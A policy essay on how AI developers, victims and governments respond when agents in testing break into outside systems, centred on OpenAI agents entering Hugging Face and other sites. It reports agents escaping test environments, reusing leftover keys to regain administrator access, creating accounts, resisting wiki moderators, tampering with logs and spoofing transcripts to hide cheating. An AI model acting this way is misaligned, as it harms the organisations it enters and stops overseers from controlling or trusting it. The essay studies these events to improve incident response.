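OpenAI's alert came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the tests at 17.37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems. By 20 July OpenAI had blocked the test from running. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of models chiefly responsible was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped training and using the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. That version had been used little, but a victim told on 23 July that everything was shut down would have been misinformed.

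An agent can also leave keys and accounts behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A developer that reports an agent as stopped therefore has to check for other running copies, and for accounts and credentials that another agent or a criminal could use.

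The best evidence that the agents have stopped comes from the victim. The Chilean hospital could watch its network for traffic from the Finnish address, or from any new address behaving the same way, while the testing firm checks its list of running agents. If the firm reports that it stopped the agent at 23.35 and the hospital finds a record that was changed at 23.50, something is still running or one of the clocks is wrong. In either case, the hospital and the firm should stay on the phone.

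OpenAI is building tools to halt tests faster, by type of task or agent. Its monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the staff on call in June received an alert and let the test continue, so the rule about pausing matters more than the speed of the alert.

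A case in Germany suggests that a developer can stop its agents without telling the victim anything. Agents used a wiki there as a message board, making their first successful edit on 24 May. When a moderator began deleting their work, they wrote backup pages. SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers who traced the activity concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down. Fortune adds that the company apparently decided not to disclose it. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated such behaviour as a research matter. The editing stopped, as the wiki's volunteers wanted, but they could not know whether it would start again.

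### Preserving and searching the records

The victim has records of what reached its machines, while the developer has the agent's commands and usually the written reasoning that preceded them. Whoever runs the machines can preserve the records within minutes by copying storage before switching anything off. OpenAI did this on 5 July, when it took a compromised internal system offline, and later preserved the files in the outside storage account. Those files led OpenAI to Hugging Face. If its staff had deleted them to clean up, the victim might have waited much longer for an answer.

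AI models have made searching incident logs faster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes giving AI agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours, where the company would have expected the work to take days.

Logs can be missing without anyone noticing until they are needed. OpenAI's status page describes a fault, introduced in November 2025, that dropped some of the audit records business customers use to see who did what in their accounts. OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of records, and opened an incident only in February 2026, after customers complained. Logs can also be false. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside researchers who investigated the agents' behaviour, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating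 pass. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. A gap in the numbering or a sudden drop in volume can reveal missing records, but comparing the developer's log with the victim's is the most reliable check, because an agent would have to falsify both in the same way.

Some records may be deleted before a victim asks for them. Many businesses use hosted models under "zero data retention", where the provider deletes each exchange as soon as it has processed it. Anthropic now keeps exchanges with its top models for 30 days, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Even that may be too short, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach internally. If a customer's agent had caused a similar breach through a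 hosted model and the delay had been 54 days, a 30-day archive would no longer have held the relevant exchanges. A victim should therefore ask for records to be preserved in its first call, before it knows what it wants to look for.

### Telling the victim what the agents touched

A first warning can be short, but to make repairs the victim needs an inventory of the affected machines, accounts and files. The developer can usually draft this inventory faster than the victim because it can read the agent's commands in order. In its August report, OpenAI listed 41 Hugging Face production machines on which its agents had run code and four private code repositories that they had downloaded. OpenAI had also contributed to Hugging Face's technical review, published in late July.

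The list of victims often grows. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the intrusion. The agents used two of the accounts as a relay or for storage and only read data in the other two. The owners of all four were also victims, but they could not have learned this from Hugging Face's first report. The agents also downloaded a private dataset from one user's account, so Hugging Face needed a precise inventory to warn others who were indirectly affected.

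A developer's inventory can be incomplete without either side knowing. Agents sometimes fetch data through outside services, which hide both the agent and what it took. According to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI χάκαραν 55 κυβερνητικές ιστοσελίδες*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times article, investigators at the forensics firm Asymmetric Security could not tell what OpenAI's agents had collected through such services from some sites, including Australia's health statistics service. The inventory is incomplete if the victim's records show an unexplained download, or if someone uses a stolen password that isn't listed. Developers should send dated versions of the inventory and mark what they have not yet searched.

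### Models and computing power for the investigation

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the attack records and the credentials in them inside Hugging Face.

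The filters worked as intended, since someone planning a break-in could submit the same records and claim to be a victim. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But a responder who depends on a provider's permission can lose a tool when it is needed, and the provider may have no one available at that hour to make an exception. The responder will at least notice a refusal immediately. Governments can also withdraw permission, as the United States did in its June directive on two of Anthropic's models. Responders outside the United States have the most reason to plan for this.

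Hosted models pose another difficulty, which Hugging Face could not have known about that week. A victim that sends its evidence to a commercial provider may be sending it to the company whose agent broke in. The provider might handle the evidence properly, but the victim would have lost the chance to decide whether that company should see it.

An open-weight model on the victim's own machines avoids most of this. Its maker cannot switch off a downloaded copy, although the model may still refuse requests because of its training. But somebody has to own suitable hardware and know how to run the model. Hugging Face has both the hardware and the skills because its business is hosting AI models, whereas the hospital in Chile would have to borrow processors and staff from a national CSIRT or a university.

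OpenAI has since tried to solve the problem by widening defenders' access to its models. By 21 July it had brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, and was helping the team use them to strengthen its defences. By then Hugging Face had already contained the attack and analysed the main log with GLM-5.2. On 3 November OpenAI wrote that it was "expanding access for trusted defenders", in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. In early November it also presented GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that it places in its highest risk category, according to The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet*. Providers are likely to have the most reason to restrict the models that would help an investigator most.

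Vetting helps responders who apply before an incident, but it does little for a victim that discovers an intrusion at night and has never heard of the programme, unless the provider can approve a request within about an hour. A national CSIRT could apply in advance and then work on behalf of hospitals and small firms, but it would need approval from several providers and a tested open-weight model in case they refuse.

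### Lending staff

The developer's engineers can explain things about an agent that nobody else can, such as why it tried a particular way into a system or whether it is likely to have left copies of what it took. They can usually do this by phone or video on the first day. OpenAI's engineers worked with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation once the companies identified the source. Both companies also hired outside specialists, and OpenAI's included the security firm CrowdStrike.

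Staff lent to a victim still answer to their employer. OpenAI writes that it retained its outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. That is not improper, but a victim should not assume that such experts will tell it everything they find. It can ask at the start what they may share, and it should keep its own investigator. If the experts leave questions unanswered, or answer only after a lawyer has reviewed their response, that is a sign that the arrangement needs to change.

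Little independent help is available. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI limited their investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover OpenAI's own response, which began on 19 July. They produced a detailed account of what the agents did and why, but a team of three is too small to provide an emergency service.

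A proper investigation would need much more access. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to some internal systems. The firms will assess models and safeguards. The tasks ITPro describes don't include helping a victim, but researchers who already know a developer's systems could start much sooner after the next incident.

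### Supporting the repair

Hugging Face did most of its repairs without OpenAI's help. Before it knew where the agents came from, it closed the weaknesses they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. At this stage, the developer helps mainly by describing the weakness exactly, which it can do in a day. Sometimes the flaw is in a third company's product. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws its agents had exploited in JFrog's software and helped test the fixes, which also protected JFrog's other customers.

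A repair can block one route and leave others open, which is easy to miss. On 5 and 6 July, after the earlier compromise of its internal system, OpenAI blocked the route its agents had used, and it restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again by another route. The attack on Hugging Face followed three days later. After the first repair, the agents still had the same task, the same persistence and a reason to look for another route. Before a victim reconnects its systems, someone should try to get in again, preferably with a model as capable as the one that first got in.

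Rebuilding too early destroys evidence. A hospital may have to rebuild immediately if patients are waiting, but it can copy a server's disk before wiping it.

OpenAI has offered governments help beyond fixing the original fault. It told Australia it would provide credits to use its models, drawn from its $1 billion Daybreak fund, and a taskforce that is to make recommendations by the end of the year, according to Zahn in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. Both offers are voluntary, and the credits are worth more to an agency that has engineers free to use them.

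### Searching for victims who have not noticed

Most of the organisations that OpenAI's agents entered did not know it, so after July the company began searching its own records. By early August it had scanned more than 7 billion logs and used 3 million GPU-hours (one AI processor running for one hour is one GPU-hour). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million.

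The review then grew. Zahn reports that OpenAI is working back month by month through about 50 petabytes of records, using roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's newest processors. The stated cost is more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month. That is about $3 per GPU-hour, which is a believable price. After a broad first search, AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine what remains.

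By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice if a model got past an organisation's security controls without authorisation or made the organisation's services harder to reach, and says it also does so in doubtful cases. A notice therefore does not always mean that the agents took private data. After a month, OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion.

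OpenAI also seems to have become quicker to report incidents. It discovered on 29 September that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website that held unpublished bushfire data, and it informed the state and Australia's signals intelligence agency after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). In the Medicare portal case, it had taken at least 29 days. But the agents had accessed the bushfire website in June, so the bushfire agency was still told more than three months after the access.

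Only the developer could carry out this search in full. A victim sees a few requests from an unfamiliar address, perhaps a rented machine or a public web service, and has no reason to connect them with an AI company. The developer can see every site the agent contacted, what it was trying to do and whether it understood that it was bypassing a barrier. Zainab Ali Majid of Asymmetric Security notes in the Newsbeast article that OpenAI has primary access to the agents' recorded reasoning, while victims hold only some records of what was downloaded.

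However, outsiders can find individual cases, sometimes first. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had linked the agents to a dozen more websites, partly through publicly readable traces. At Vanderbilt University, a public statistics page showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. Asymmetric Security linked the agents to 55 government websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the International Energy Agency. OpenAI said most of the identified activity was ordinary research, such as reading public pages.

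These finds are the only outside check on OpenAI's review, and a weak one, because they cover only agents that left public traces. OpenAI chose the criteria, the search models and the order of the months. An outside team could test the process by planting a few known intrusions in the records and counting how many the search finds. California's attorney general, who has sued the company, counts 80 incidents that in his view show a loss of control. That number cannot be compared with the 100 notifications, because one incident can affect several organisations and a notification can concern a minor incident.

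### When an evaluator runs the agent

In the Hugging Face case, one company owned the model, ran the test and kept the records. Responsibility was more divided in some other incidents of 2026. Irregular, a contractor that tests how well AI models can attack computers, had incidents with models from several companies. Agents run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, acted without authorisation during tests in July. OpenAI has said that these incidents were separate from the one at Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

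Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). According to Aaj TV, Anthropic said that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped, which suggests that it had not been watching the agents live. Meta has also disclosed that a model reached real organisations during evaluations (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

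These disclosures do not establish who warned or helped the affected organisations, but this does not mean that nobody did. We can still compare who was in a position to help.

| Who runs the test | Who can stop the agent | Who holds the records | Who should call the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, as with Hugging Face | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A contractor testing several companies' models | The contractor; a developer can also cut off its own hosted model | The contractor has the whole test, each developer at most its own model's part | The contractor, which must also tell each developer |
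| A government institute | The institute; a developer can also cut off its own hosted model | The institute has the whole test, the developer at most its model's part | The institute, together with the national CSIRT |

When a contractor runs the test, each party may assume that another has called the victim. The contractor may also hesitate to tell a victim that a client's model broke in, and the developer may not want to discuss a test it did not run. The safest rule is for whoever runs the agent to call the victim first and for the developer to follow with the explanation. The developer should then search its own records, because a model that escaped from one evaluator's test may have done the same in another evaluator's test or while a customer was using it.

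A government can more easily help a foreign victim when one of its own institutes ran the test that caused the intrusion. If Chile asked Britain about an intrusion by the AI Security Institute's agent, the British government would already hold the log of the test and could decide for itself to share it. If a private British firm had run the test, the government would first have to get the log from the firm.

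### Victims without a security team

The response to the Hugging Face intrusion shows that the technical capacity exists, at least in large AI companies. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could use thousands of processors, bring in outside experts and assign staff from across the company. Hugging Face had a monitoring system that caught the agents, staff who worked around the clock, and a model and machines to read the attack log. If either company had been less well equipped, explaining the intrusion would probably have taken longer.

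Many of the other victims had nothing comparable. According to Fortune, one was a high school teacher who had set up a chemistry wiki, which the agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. The teacher could not have analysed 17,000 events and would have had little use for a joint forensic investigation. For a victim like that, the developer has to do nearly everything: stop the agents, remove what they left, explain what happened in plain language and name a person to write to. An engineer might do that for one wiki in an afternoon, but helping 100 organisations in several languages requires a permanent team. A developer that builds the team only after an incident will be late in helping the first victims.

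## Legal obstacles, costs and liability

A developer with the staff and records to help a foreign victim may still hesitate because its lawyers see a legal risk in sharing logs, sending tools or accessing someone else's computer. For most of these risks, the law has an exception that covers at least part of an emergency, but a company that starts looking for it after the break-in can lose hours or days.

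### Warning a competitor

Antitrust law matters when a developer wants to alert its rivals, compare logs with them or agree with them to suspend a dangerous kind of test. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is similar. A cautious company may therefore delay such an alert until a competition lawyer has read it. Antitrust law hardly affects contact between a developer and a victim, because a developer such as OpenAI does not compete with a hospital or a health insurer.

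Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 joint statement on cyber threat information by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. The agencies considered properly designed sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if it covered technical matters such as threat signatures and defensive measures, and not prices, output or business plans. Incident reports and model vulnerabilities resemble the technical matters, while release dates and the pace of development are much closer to business plans. A developer can tell its rivals which software flaw its agents exploited, but it should leave out that it is delaying its next model by two months, because the rivals do not need to know that to protect themselves.

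Officials see little need for an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

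The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as prompt Justice Department letters on specific proposals. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not say how many experts it consulted. It also asked about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, which are much harder to defend than an alert about a break-in. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing law only partially protects such agreements.

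Guidance would shorten the legal review but would not stop private lawsuits, because it binds only the agencies that issue it. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow statutory exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the effort in September. The annual defence bill was still pending at the start of December.

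### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* goes further than the 2014 statement. It allows companies to exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. The exemption also covers "assistance" with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so one developer could lend another an engineer.

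Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, an indicator can be a method of defeating a security control, or a description of the harm an incident caused and the data taken. Neither requires a human attacker, so companies can use the Act after a control incident. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow the Act's rules. This protection is narrower than the antitrust exemption because it does not cover other assistance, so a victim can still sue if a developer's engineer accidentally wipes its server. The Act creates no duty to share or to warn, and it does not affect contracts or trade secrets.

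The Act's protection also does not cover sharing with many foreign victims. The U.S. Code (2023) excludes any "foreign power" from its definitions of the organisations covered, and in American surveillance law that term includes foreign governments and their components. An American developer would probably be protected when sharing indicators with a private hospital in Chile, but not with a public one or with Services Australia. The exclusion does not prohibit such sharing. Congress could extend the protection to sharing with the response teams and public hospitals of friendly countries.

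At the start of December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. It first expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to attach a ban on government pressure on social media companies.

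*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul should lose the chair in January. Without another extension, the Act will have lapsed by then. A short lapse may have little practical effect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had seen little change under the temporary renewals. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants. These could include AI developers that have never shared information this way.

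### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls restrict certain technology even when it leaves a country by email or telephone. An engineer who explains to a foreign hospital how an AI agent broke in may be describing technology for "intrusion software", which is on the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States, Britain, Canada and Finland are among the governments that coordinate their export rules through this arrangement.

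In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the controls on intrusion software technology. The exemption defines incident response as exchanging necessary information with the people responsible for fixing an incident or coordinating the repair. The United States has adopted the exemption, so an engineer who explains an attack to a foreign victim normally needs no licence. A developer could not use the exemption to send the victim a controlled model to reproduce the attack, because it covers only information.

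A government can also impose controls on a model at short notice. The June directive that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide was an export control. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know its legal basis and that a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. In November, lawmakers sought stricter controls on chips. If the department restricts a model again, an exception for incident response would let a foreign CSIRT keep using it during an emergency.

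*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that export controls leave less room for international cooperation and make countries less willing to take part. The report comes from the World Internet Conference in Beijing, and China is the main target of American controls. The argument is plausible for joint research, but the Wassenaar exemption shows that governments can keep strict controls and still allow help after an incident.

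Sanctions can block ordinary technical work. If the hospital were in Iran, American rules would prohibit most exports of services to it, and analysing its logs is a service. A brief warning carries less legal risk, but a company might still ask the Treasury before sending one. An individual licence can take weeks or months. The Treasury can instead issue a general licence, which permits a class of transactions without separate applications, as it has for some humanitarian trade. A general licence for AI incident response would let the engineer start work on the first night.

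### Personal data and trade secrets

The agent's log in the invented Chilean case contains patients' names, and a copy is on the rented machine in Finland. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Finnish cloud company needs a legal basis to transfer personal data outside the EU. It can send data relatively freely to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, including Britain and, for commercial organisations, Canada. American companies qualify if they have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission had not recognised Chile's protection as adequate by the start of 2026.

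The company could sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses with the hospital, but that takes time. Article 49 of the GDPR also allows transfers for important reasons of public interest, for legal claims, and to protect the vital interests of people who cannot consent. These exceptions could cover an urgent transfer that protects patients, but regulators interpret them narrowly and do not accept them for routine exchange. The quickest solution is to remove the patients' details and send the times, commands and file names first. CSIRTs and cloud companies that expect to exchange full logs should sign the clauses in advance.

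The log may also contain trade secrets, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model or the testing firm's methods. An owner who discloses a secret under a confidentiality agreement normally keeps legal protection for it, so trade-secret law is less of an obstacle than many companies assume. The contract between the developer and the testing firm is the bigger problem. If it forbids the firm to disclose anything about the test, an employee who wants to warn the hospital on Friday night must first find someone in Canada who can give permission.

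American law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. EU law protects disclosures that expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Neither exception clearly covers sending a log to a foreign hospital so it can repair its records. Developers can avoid the problem by adding to every testing contract a clause that lets the tester give victims whatever they need to contain an incident.

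### Confidential exchange between regulators

Regulators have their own secrecy duties. Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires authorities to protect confidential information they receive, including source code and trade secrets. This would normally prevent the AI Office from forwarding a developer's confidential incident report to Chile.

The exception in Article 78(5) depends on a confidentiality agreement with the foreign regulator, and negotiating one during an incident would take too long. The exception also covers only regulatory authorities, so the AI Office could not use it to write directly to the hospital.

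A Chilean regulator that received the report might then be unable to pass it on to the hospital, which would need to know which accounts the agent had used in order to close them. The agreement should therefore permit the receiving regulator to give victims the facts they need to contain the incident.

Similar restrictions exist inside the United States. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws limit what states may share from assessments of companies' internal use of AI, citing Illinois. Such limits could leave information about an unreleased model with a state agency that has no power to act on it abroad.

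### Entering someone else's machine to stop an agent

If the hospital's technicians found a password that the agent had left behind for the rented machine in Finland, they could log in and stop the agent within a minute, but they would probably be committing a crime. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer without right. Finnish law makes it an offence to break into a computer with someone else's access code. A prosecutor might drop the case because the technicians meant well, but no lawyer could promise that in advance.

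Likewise, if the agent has copied itself to the hospital's server, the developer's engineers need the hospital's permission to log in and delete it, even though the agent is theirs. The 2015 American Act allows a company to run defensive measures on its own systems, or on another organisation's with its written consent. The Act's definition of defensive measures excludes those that destroy, disable or substantially harm someone else's system without that consent.

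Written consent can be short:

> We authorise your two engineers to log in to our appointment server until 6.00 on Sunday, solely to stop the agent and copy the files it left.

The hospital can give this consent for its own server, but the cloud company or its customer has to give it for the machine in Finland. Courts can sometimes authorize action without consent. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of American email servers without first telling their owners. But an American warrant gives the FBI no authority over a machine in Finland, and acting there without permission could violate Finnish sovereignty.

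A cloud company can avoid all this by reserving the right in its contracts to suspend a machine after a credible report of an attack, as many already do. The hospital then needs only to phone the company and give its staff convincing evidence of the attack.

### Getting evidence through the police

The hospital can also ask the Chilean police to obtain the Finnish records. Chile, Finland, Britain and Canada all belong to the Budapest Convention, which works in stages:

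1. Chile's 24-hour contact point asks Finland to preserve the data. The cloud company must then keep it for at least 60 days but does not hand it over yet.
2. If the preserved traffic data shows that a provider in another country was involved, Finland quickly tells Chile enough to identify that provider.
3. Chile sends a formal request for the contents, and the Finnish authorities obtain them under Finnish law.

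The last stage is slow. In 2014 the convention's committee found that such requests typically took 6 to 24 months. Preservation is therefore the most useful part in the first days, because it stops evidence from disappearing while the request is pending.

In an emergency, the convention's Second Protocol lets the contact points obtain stored data from a service provider faster, without a formal request for legal assistance. An emergency means a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety, so an incident that causes hospital patients to miss treatment could qualify, but one affecting the Medicare statistics portal could not. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and by mid-2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. Governments should check whether it is in force before they rely on it.

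The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a similar network of contact points and could reach countries outside the Budapest Convention, including China and Russia. It also covers electronic evidence of other crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. It opened for signature in October 2025 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. UN treaties often take several years to reach that number. Criticism of the convention's safeguards by human rights groups may slow ratification in some countries.

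The fastest procedure operates within the EU. Since August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state has been able to order a service provider in another to produce electronic evidence within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. This rule could benefit a hospital in Spain but not one in Chile.

### When nobody intended the break-in

All these procedures serve criminal investigations, and the offence of illegal access requires intent. In the invented case, the testing firm intended the agent to attack a test network and did not know that the agent could reach a hospital. Criminal law does not treat the agent as a person who can form an intention. If nobody committed an offence, the Chilean police have no basis to ask Finland for the log.

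The gap has little effect on the first night, because a foreign break-in looks like a criminal offence and police can investigate it. It matters more once the testing firm explains on Monday that nobody directed the attack, because prosecutors may then close the case while the hospital still needs the evidence. A developer could therefore deprive a victim of police help by giving an honest account of what happened.

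Other offences close part of the gap. The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of ordinary crimes, so Chile could investigate whether someone negligently injured a patient. Computer offences based on recklessness help less, because the English offence still requires a person to know that the act is unauthorised and the American one requires intentional access. A company that knew its agents were inside a hospital's network and let them continue would therefore be easier to prosecute than one that had not noticed.

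The hospital could instead seek evidence for a civil claim. American federal courts can order a company in their district to produce documents for foreign litigation, including lawsuits not yet filed. This is useful because many large developers are American, but the developer can contest the order, so it helps more with getting compensation than with containing the incident. A better solution would be a power to require that records be preserved and disclosed when an agent has entered someone's system, regardless of anyone's intent. A CSIRT or an AI regulator could use that power without treating the incident as a crime.

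### Who pays for the help

The nuclear Assistance Convention assumes that the helper did not cause the accident. Under Article 7, a state deciding whether to help without charge must consider factors such as where the accident began and the needs of developing countries. If the helper charges, the requesting state must promptly reimburse it for the services and related expenses.

Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the convention also bars the requesting state from suing helpers over injury or damage they cause on its territory while assisting. That state must also deal with claims by other people and compensate the helpers for their own injuries and lost equipment. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, and a state can opt out of them when it joins. Visiting personnel are also immune from arrest and legal process for acts in the course of their duties.

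These rules would encourage an uninvolved security firm to help after an AI incident, but they work poorly when the helper is the developer whose agent caused it. The developer could bill the victim's government for explaining what its agent had done. Immunity could also cause confusion unless it covered only new damage from the repair work. With that limit, an engineer who lost a file while restoring the hospital's records could be protected, while the developer remained liable for the records its agent had deleted.

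### Claims for the original damage

In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone who suffers damage from a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This would help someone who has no access to the agent's log.

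The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the incidents of that summer. It has three other limits:

- Only natural persons can claim. An injured patient in Spain could sue, but the hospital could not recover its own costs.
- It covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes.
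- A manufacturer can escape liability if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which matters when the agent runs on an unreleased model.

A hospital therefore has to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Courts in the EU normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, so a Chilean hospital suing in the EU would usually have to argue its case under Chilean law.

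In the United States, claims depend mainly on state law. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. Many courts refuse compensation for financial loss without injury or property damage, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as property. The federal computer crime statute allows some civil claims for violations of the statute, but not claims for negligent software design. Since January 2026, California has prevented defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

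An American judge can dismiss a foreign victim's case if a court abroad is clearly the more convenient place to hear it. A victim who then wins at home may still have to enforce the judgment against a company whose assets are in California.

### One incident under two payment rules

In this invented example, an agent run by a developer in country A damages the booking system of a railway company in country C. The railway spends $2 million on recovery. At country C's request, country A asks the developer to search its logs, which costs the developer $600,000. That search is modest compared with OpenAI's review of its own records, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

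One possible rule copies the nuclear treaty, so country C reimburses the cost of the help. The treaty leaves the original damage to ordinary liability law, under which the railway's claim fails. The other rule makes the party whose agent caused the damage pay all reasonable costs.

| Cost | Nuclear-style reimbursement | Payment by the party that caused the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, $2 million | Railway | Developer |
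| Log search, $600,000 | Country C's government | Developer |
| Developer's total | Nothing | $2.6 million |

If neither rule applied and no claim succeeded, the railway would bear its $2 million and the developer its $600,000. Country A could reach the same result under the nuclear model by waiving reimbursement, if the developer agreed to absorb the cost.

The rules also affect how each side behaves. If country C pays for the search, it may ask for a narrow one and miss some of the damage, while the developer has little reason to keep costs down. If the developer pays, it has a reason to monitor its agents better, but also to end the search early and dispute its role. The railway might spend too freely on new equipment, so the rule should cover only reasonable recovery costs. If a court found the railway 25% responsible because it had ignored a known flaw, the railway would bear $500,000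 of the recovery cost and the developer would pay $2.1 million.

Combining the two rules would work better than using either alone. The developer would pay for its own search and for the damage. Country C would reimburse uninvolved helpers and later recover that money from the developer, so helpers would not have to wait for a decision on fault before being paid.

### When a state answers for a developer

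Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs but not normally for that of private companies. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts and governments widely use as a guide to customary law, set out the main exceptions. A state is responsible for a company's conduct when the company exercises governmental powers under the state's law, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A state does not become responsible for a developer's conduct merely by regulating the developer or buying its products.

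The US government is therefore not responsible for the Medicare breach merely because OpenAI is American. To the extent that a state accepts the due diligence rule described earlier, it can still breach its own duty by failing to act against harm it knows about. If an agent run by Britain's AI Security Institute entered a Chilean hospital's network, the intrusion would be attributable to Britain because the institute is part of the government. Chile would still have to show that the intrusion broke an international obligation. Britain does not accept that a general rule of sovereignty prohibits every unauthorised intrusion into another state's networks.

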